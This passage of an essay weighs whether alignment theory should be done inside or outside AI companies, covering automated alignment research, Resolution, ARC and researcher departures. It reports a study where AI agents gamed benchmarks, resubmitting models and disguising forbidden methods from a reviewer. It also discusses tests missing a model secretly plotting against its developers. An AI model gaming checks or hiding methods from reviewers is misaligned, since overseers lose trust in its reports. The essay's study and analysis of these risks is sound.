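Christiano gives another reason for starting now that does not depend on AI doing the research. If existing alignment methods break down, governments and companies may slow AI development to gain time for a new approach. In *Returning to ARC*, he expects the slowdown to add months or years, though he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not.

He also doubts that people would use the time well while dealing with immediate threats. AI systems' strategic and conceptual work could still be "slop", meaning work that looks good in the short term but isn't. Even very competent systems could not do everything in parallel, because some steps depend on others. And if AI did find a solution in an unfamiliar field, people might take a long time to understand it well enough to trust it.

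Christiano wouldn't bet on a strategy of waiting for the methods to fail and learning from the failure what to fix. He thinks researchers can already study the problem, because a model that tries to hack into a company's website to get a reward and one that tries to take over a government could differ mainly in how capable they are. He adds that his 2016 description of transformative AI fits the systems of 2026 well, and he expects the remaining changes before broadly superhuman AI to be no larger. He is judging his own forecast, but his assessment is some evidence that people can prepare for AI systems that do not exist yet.

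His argument supports ARC better than it supports agent foundations. ARC's methods are for neural networks, and a developer in a crisis could try them on the model causing the trouble. If agent foundations produced a better definition of "what would happen if I did otherwise", that developer would still have years of further work to do.

### What automated researchers have done

The best public test of AI as an alignment researcher is an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Each team of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce one kind of bad behaviour in a small language model. The ten kinds tested included deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and got a score. It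 then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a benchmark score from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and their overall result was the geometric mean of the fractions closed. Closing 9% of the gap on one benchmark and 36% on another gives √(0.09 × 0.36) = 18%, while making no progress on one of them gives zero.

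The agents succeeded on all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and his co-authors then paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours on an idea of their own. On all seven problems the researchers tried, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

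An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the chips used for training. A human researcher who took the full eight hours cost $1,200. At these prices, Teixeira's worry about computing power does not yet apply to small experiments.

Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which seems to count against Nesov. But both groups had read the published research, most of it written by people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the fuller version on Anthropic's blog, reports that 98% of the agents' methods against flattery followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When the team removed the literature review from one run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. This supports Nesov's view that existing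 research steers AI researchers, though the comparison used only one run of each kind.

The agents also had benchmarks that measured their progress. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. Even with benchmarks and a monitor, the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually they resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer.

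### Mistakes that look like progress

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that lack clear standards of success. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but are much worse at judging what an experiment on a weak model implies about a superhuman one.

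AI could make mistakes on such tasks harder to find. If developers train it to produce research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Its mistakes may not resemble human ones, and it can produce more papers than anyone can check carefully. Copies of one model are also likely to have the same blind spots.

Shared blind spots matter most when people combine many results. Suppose that ten tests each have a 50% chance of passing a model that is secretly plotting against its developers. If the tests are independent, such a model has about a 0.1% chance of passing all ten. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and a plotting model would pass them all if it is false, the chance is about 10%. Anyone who treated the tests as independent would then underestimate that chance by a factor of about 100, even if they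 were right about each test on its own.

In most sciences, later results expose mistakes. Griffin points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for AISI's alignment team, that developers who want to make AI more capable can often try something, see what happens and adjust. In alignment, the experiment that would show whether an idea works may be too dangerous to run. AI could therefore speed up work on making AI more capable more than it speeds up work on making it safe.

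Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions: training AI on tasks that people can judge and predicting how it will behave on tasks they can't, or using scalable oversight, such as debate. Learning theory could help with the first, and debate theory is part of the second. Safe automation may therefore need some of the theory that people hope to automate, which is another reason to start on that theory before AI can do the work.

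Irving, who co-wrote the paper, is relying on automation at Resolution anyway. Resolution argues that theory is easier to automate safely because a proof filters out false progress much better than an experiment does. It says a proof is worth a thousand experiments, and even a rough proof is worth hundreds. These numbers are more rhetoric than measurement, but a second filter can help a great deal. Suppose AI produces 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. If an experiment passes every good idea and 10% of the bad ones, 109 survive and about 9% of those are good. If a proof then filters those independently with the same error rate, about 20 survive and half are good.

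The benefit disappears if both filters let through the same bad ideas. Resolution concedes that its theories will describe simplified systems, so even a flawless proof will leave doubts that an experiment could reduce. Resolution is also not confident that automation will work in time.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, is more optimistic about experiments. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he argues that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but that some other alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate. He and Resolution could both be right, because a proof can be easy to check even when it is hard to judge whether its assumptions fit real AI systems.

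### Cheap proofs and expensive definitions

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He had guessed that the maximum number of pairs of points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Generations of mathematicians had failed to settle this, so the result shows that AI can now do some very hard mathematics. But Erdős had already supplied a precise question, and other mathematicians could check the answer.

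Alignment theorists often lack such a question. For example, nobody has written down a mathematical statement whose proof would solve the five-and-ten problem. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and in June 2026 it said that AI did not yet have the research judgement of the best people. Logical induction shows how useful a good definition can be, since its many guarantees all follow from one condition.

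The table divides some of this research into tasks that a proof or a test can settle and tasks that need judgement.

| Research | A proof or test can settle | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Whether honesty wins under given rules | Whether real judges and models fit the assumptions |
| ARC's estimation methods | Whether a method beats sampling on a given kind of network | What should count as an unusual reason for a good result |
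| Learning theory | Which solutions an ideal learner prefers | Which quantities matter for safety in real training |
| Agent foundations | What a given decision rule makes an agent do | What "if I did otherwise" should mean |

The unit distance result is much better evidence about the first column than about the second. AI may also become good at choosing definitions, but this would be harder to notice because no benchmark measures it.

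Cheaper proofs make alignment theory more tractable, but only up to a point. The project in the earlier example costs $1 million and would bring a company $200,000 and the rest of the world $5 million. If 80% of the cost is for proofs and AI makes them 50 times cheaper, the total falls to $216,000. Even free proofs could not bring it below $200,000, because the rest pays for judgement that AI has not made cheaper. At $216,000, an outside funder does about $24 of good per dollar, up from $5.20.

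But if proofs were 85% of the original cost, the total would fall to $167,000. That is less than the company would gain, so it would have reason to do the project itself, and a grant to outsiders for it would add little. Cheaper proofs therefore raise the value of outside funding until the research is cheap enough for companies to do, and then remove most of that value. Companies are well placed to take over because they own the models and can use them at cost.

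This will probably happen first where the problem is already precise, as in much of debate theory and some of ARC's work. A company could assign a few hundred agents to a published conjecture without employing any alignment theorists. It can't do the same for mechanistic anomaly detection or the five-and-ten problem until somebody turns them into conjectures. If outside theorists did this, Jurkovic's problem would also be less serious, because a leader with no interest in agent foundations might still let AI work on a well-known open problem.

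## Whether organisations outside the companies are the right home

The argument from neglect is that the world needs more alignment theory and that people outside the AI companies should do it. Someone who accepts only the first claim could apply for a job at Google DeepMind, which already employs a few theorists. Whether theorists should work inside or outside the companies depends on how much good theory they would produce in each place, how freely they could publish bad news, and how likely a developer would be to use their results.

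### Resolution's reasons for independence

Resolution is the largest attempt to do this work outside the companies. It launched in June 2026, under the name Sequent, with researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Its founders include the learning theorist Jesse Hoogland, Irving, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. By comparison, Arb Research estimated that 14 to 73 people in total worked on eight lines of theory in 2025.

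Resolution gives two reasons why its founders didn't join an AI company instead. One is that it "might need to yell". If its research finds only obstacles to alignment, it can say so more loudly from outside. Irving later told 80,000 Hours that he had put this badly, because it sounded as if Resolution would yell only at the end. He wants it to publish obstacles all the time and to celebrate them as much as successes. Complexity theorists already do this. Three of their most famous results show why common kinds of proof cannot settle P versus NP, the question of whether one can quickly solve every problem whose answers one can quickly check.

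Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed this independence. He wrote in *Import AI 461* that groups like Resolution could raise the alarm if the companies were doing something dangerous.

However, people inside the companies can raise the alarm too. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the following days, heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

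Independence therefore matters more for specific warnings than for general ones. An employee who warns that superintelligence might kill everyone need not reveal anything about the company's methods. An employee would find it harder to publish a proof that the company's main method of supervising its models will fail, especially if the evidence includes confidential details of training. An outsider doesn't need permission to publish such a proof, but one who depends on the company for early access to its models also has a reason to soften criticism.

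Resolution's other reason is that safety research at the companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. A company might promise a new recruit the freedom to do theory, but urgent work on the next model could still take over. Irving thinks researchers at the companies keep doing experiments partly out of habit, because they have seen experiments work again and again. He says the companies used to be a bit dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but still haven't built theory teams.

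Leaving the companies does not remove this pressure. Resolution expects to face it too, and plans to give each of its research directors considerable control over topics and hiring. MIRI was always independent, yet it gave up agent foundations to focus on communication and policy.

### What outsiders give up

Resolution admits that working inside a company would solve the problems of getting access to models, keeping them secure, and seeing how the company trains them.

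A company may refuse to share an unreleased model with a group that could let someone steal it, and governments sometimes influence that decision too. Good security costs about the same for a small group as for a large one. At a hypothetical $3 million a year, it would cost $600,000 per person for a group of five and $37,500 per person for a group of 80. This is one reason Resolution wants to be big.

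Outside organisations can't fully see how companies train their models, and money can't solve that. Irving says a company may have thousands of different ways of prompting one model to generate data for training the next, and that much of this is invisible from outside. He hopes to use a toy version instead, in which a model trains on text, generates more text, trains on that, and so on. If the toy version reproduced known oddities of real models, theorists could study those oddities without seeing a company's code, but they might never find out if it left out whatever causes the trouble in real training.

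How much outside researchers need access to the companies' models depends on the research. ARC's method has to follow a model throughout its training, so somebody would eventually have to use it inside a company. Research on a model's "personas", the groups of traits that tend to appear together in its behaviour, can often use small models that anyone can download, and agent foundations research needs no access to models.

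Some important discoveries, such as the problem of obfuscated arguments, did not need a model. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI, where she had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know them. She found several dishonest ways to win and changed the rules to stop them, until she got stuck on obfuscated arguments. A university could have run the same experiment, but OpenAI paid for it, so companies have at times been a good place for this kind of work.

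### From a theorem to a frontier model

If outside theorists prove that some version of debate makes honesty the winning strategy, four more things have to happen before the proof makes a frontier model safer.

Somebody first has to turn the theorem into a method researchers can test. This fails if the theorem's assumptions have no counterpart in real training. For example, honesty might be the best strategy in a game while ordinary training never finds it, in which case Resolution says debate would be useless. A test can also come too early. Irving says today's models can manage only a few rounds of debate before their accuracy collapses, whereas people can argue for hours. A poor result now might mean the method is wrong or the models are too weak, and a good result might not hold for stronger models.

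Engineers then have to make the method work at scale. Resolution plans no large training runs of its own. Irving expects to hand companies advice of the form "this algorithm fails, that one works, try the second on your own systems". The companies would have to do the tuning, and they might give up too soon. At OpenAI in the summer of 2017, Christiano and Alec Radford tried training a language model on human ratings. It didn't work then, but the method is now standard. OpenAI had people who believed in it and could try again when the models improved, whereas an outside group would have to persuade a company to try again.

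The method must also be fast enough for companies to adopt. Irving thinks the algorithms that work for alignment might be 2 to 10 times slower than those that don't. If training a model normally takes three months, slowing all of it by a factor of two delays the release by three months, and slowing it by a factor of ten delays the release by 27 months. Few companies would accept either delay with a rival close behind. But if the method slows only the last tenth of training, the delay is between 9 and 81 days. Theorists can therefore make adoption more likely by finding out which part of training needs the slower method.

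Finally, a developer has to choose to use the method. One willing developer may not be enough, since a rival that refuses could still build a dangerous system. Outsiders have an advantage because they can offer the method to every company, while a company may keep its discoveries secret.

If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of success, about 6% of good theorems would end up in a frontier model. If working inside a company raised the chances for engineering and for the developer's decision to 80% each, the share would rise to 16%. An outside group would then have to produce more than two and a half times as many good theorems per dollar to have the same effect. These numbers are invented, but they show how theory could be badly neglected and still be worth doing inside a company.

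The record so far is poor. Resolution concedes that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at frontier scale, and it calls the challenge of doing so within two or three years "immense". That record is weak evidence about what a large organisation could do, because those nonprofits have been small and few.

Outsiders have changed the companies' behaviour in other areas. Irving believes AISI has already strengthened the companies' safeguards, partly through its own research and partly by being an independent voice. When an outsider gets past a safeguard on a model already on sale, the company can see that the safeguard has failed, but a theorem about future systems gives it no such demonstration. Theorists may therefore struggle to influence the companies more because of the kind of research they do than because of where they do it.

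### Why a company would use what it would not fund

A company that gains too little from alignment theory to pay for it may also gain too little to use it. This would be a serious problem for the argument from neglect, because the incentives that keep companies from doing the research would also make outsiders' research useless.

The two decisions are different, though. Before the research starts, a company has to consider the cost, the risk of failure and the years of waiting. Once outsiders have published a working method, the company only has to decide whether it is worth using. The earlier project cost $1 million and was worth $200,000 to the company and $5 million to everyone else. If a charity has paid for the research, the company should adopt the result if doing so costs less than $200,000. If adoption costs $500,000, the company will refuse, but a funder can secure the $5 million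 benefit by paying the other $300,000. Donors to theory may therefore do well to keep some money for engineering.

So companies may well adopt a cheap method, but they would need some other reason to adopt an expensive one. Regulation could provide that reason by making every developer bear the same cost. Irving thinks even a short pause, or a little government coordination, might be enough for companies to use slower but safer algorithms. Companies cannot easily arrange this among themselves because, as Benton (2026) points out in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, agreeing to hold back together would currently risk breaking antitrust law. Even a willing government could require only a method that already exists, so somebody has to do the theory first.

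A crisis might also change a company's mind. If its usual methods stopped working, it would do almost anything to get alternatives, provided they were nearly ready to use. Christiano wants ARC to prepare for this situation.

A company's own staff are another possible source of pressure. Fortune (2024) reported that experienced AI researchers had received pay packages as high as $10 million. It suggested that a commitment to safety was becoming an advantage in hiring, after Jan Leike left OpenAI to do much the same job at Anthropic. A company that competes this hard for people has some reason to adopt a method they care about. However, Coxon said that many of his colleagues at Anthropic had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work safe. They might gladly adopt a method their own team could use, but they are less likely to insist on one that delays a release.

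### Nonprofits, universities and governments

"Outside the companies" covers several kinds of employer. The table compares what is typical of each.

| Employer | Pay | Freedom | Computing power | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large nonprofit | Above university pay at Resolution, but without shares in a company | Can criticise companies, but must satisfy donors | Enough for small and medium experiments | As long as the grant lasts |
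| University | Modest | Professors mostly choose their own topics | Usually little | Long with tenure, short for students |
| Government institute | Below company pay | Limited by government policy | Varies, sometimes with early access to models | Can change with the government |
| AI company | Highest | The company controls publication | Most | Usually short, unless a leader protects the work |

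Universities seem best suited to the slowest research. A tenured mathematician can spend ten years on the five-and-ten problem without needing chips or a donor's approval. Universities also help with faster theory, as when academics in California and Texas repaired the prover-estimator theorem. But Resolution complains that much good work moves "at academic speed" while the companies move much faster. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years would want full-time teams that can hire engineers and buy a lot of computing power.

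Governments offer a different kind of influence that could help get theory used, because officials who understand a result can press every developer to adopt it. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving calls coordination important and short of resources. He told 80,000 Hours that working at AISI had brought him close to national security experts and policymakers. Other governments also paid more attention when AISI presented research by independent groups, such as METR, together with its own.

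AISI also had weaknesses as a home for theory. Irving says it can hire talented junior people much more easily than senior researchers. Several members of its alignment team, including Irving, then left for Resolution. He left for family reasons, so his move is weak evidence about whether governments can support such work.

Christiano's and Irving's careers don't suggest that one kind of organisation is best for this work. Both worked at OpenAI while it was developing training on human ratings. That method succeeded inside a company, but it also improved the product. Its success therefore does not show that a company would have developed a method with no commercial use. Christiano later pursued worst-case theory at ARC, and now sits on OpenAI's board. Irving took debate from OpenAI to Google DeepMind, then to a government and a nonprofit. The idea survived more because he kept working on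 it than because any one employer did. Both men are unusually well known, and a younger theorist could not count on finding a new sponsor each time.

### Whether safety researchers should leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work there is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio does not expect enough regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it. He grants that people inside have far more information and resources than the public, which is a reason to stay.

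Bengio is recruiting for his own nonprofit, LawZero, which aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". He also says people come to believe what lets them continue work they love, as he did for years.

Benton had left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks earlier to join METR. He thinks that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that independent checks could change the companies' incentives. His example supports leaving to inspect the companies, which is different from leaving to do theory.

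Irving argues more narrowly that the companies already have so many safety researchers that one more or one fewer makes little difference there. If one of a company's 200 safety researchers moves to a government team of ten, the company loses 0.5% of its safety staff and the government team grows by 10%. Irving thinks it would probably be bad if all the safety researchers left the companies, but that many more should leave.

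Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, a decision he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He argued, while stressing his uncertainty, that this might be the most useful thing he could do for AI safety, although he also supports restraint in making AI more capable. His work can reach a product without most of the steps a theorem would need, because Anthropic can train its next model on what he helps to write.

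Benton says many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people may replace them if they leave, but they may take part in doing enormous harm if they stay. A company also needs someone inside who understands an outsider's method before it can use that method, as Cohen and Levinthal argued of firms in general.

This last point weakens Irving's argument when it comes to theorists. A company with 200 safety researchers may have only three who can follow the mathematics of debate. If one of them leaves, the company loses a third of its ability to judge and adopt new results. So the case for leaving is weaker for a theorist than for someone who runs the same kind of experiments as dozens of colleagues, even though Resolution has most reason to recruit theorists.

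### The effect on smaller groups

Large outside employers can also hire people away from small ones. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers who can help found teams is already one of the main limits on spending new money in the field, and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting such people itself. If a group of five loses the person who understands its main idea, the work may stop.

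A merger can be worthwhile despite that drawback if it makes ideas spread faster. Resolution points out that if superintelligence is only a few years away, separate groups that share ideas every six months would get very few rounds of exchange before it arrives. In three years there would be six. Its founders joined forces partly because their work fits together. Learning theory might show when in training to intervene, and scalable oversight might show what behaviour to aim for. But people who share an office and a chief scientist may also come to share assumptions, and the field would then have fewer independent lines of research than its budget suggests.

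Resolution hopes to limit the damage by publishing quickly, passing on some of its grant and sharing its tools for automated research, though its security rules might prevent it from sharing the tools. It does not currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so students may lose their supervisors to Resolution without being able to follow them. It would like the field to create more positions for young researchers with their own ideas. A donor who thinks Resolution already has enough money could fund these positions.
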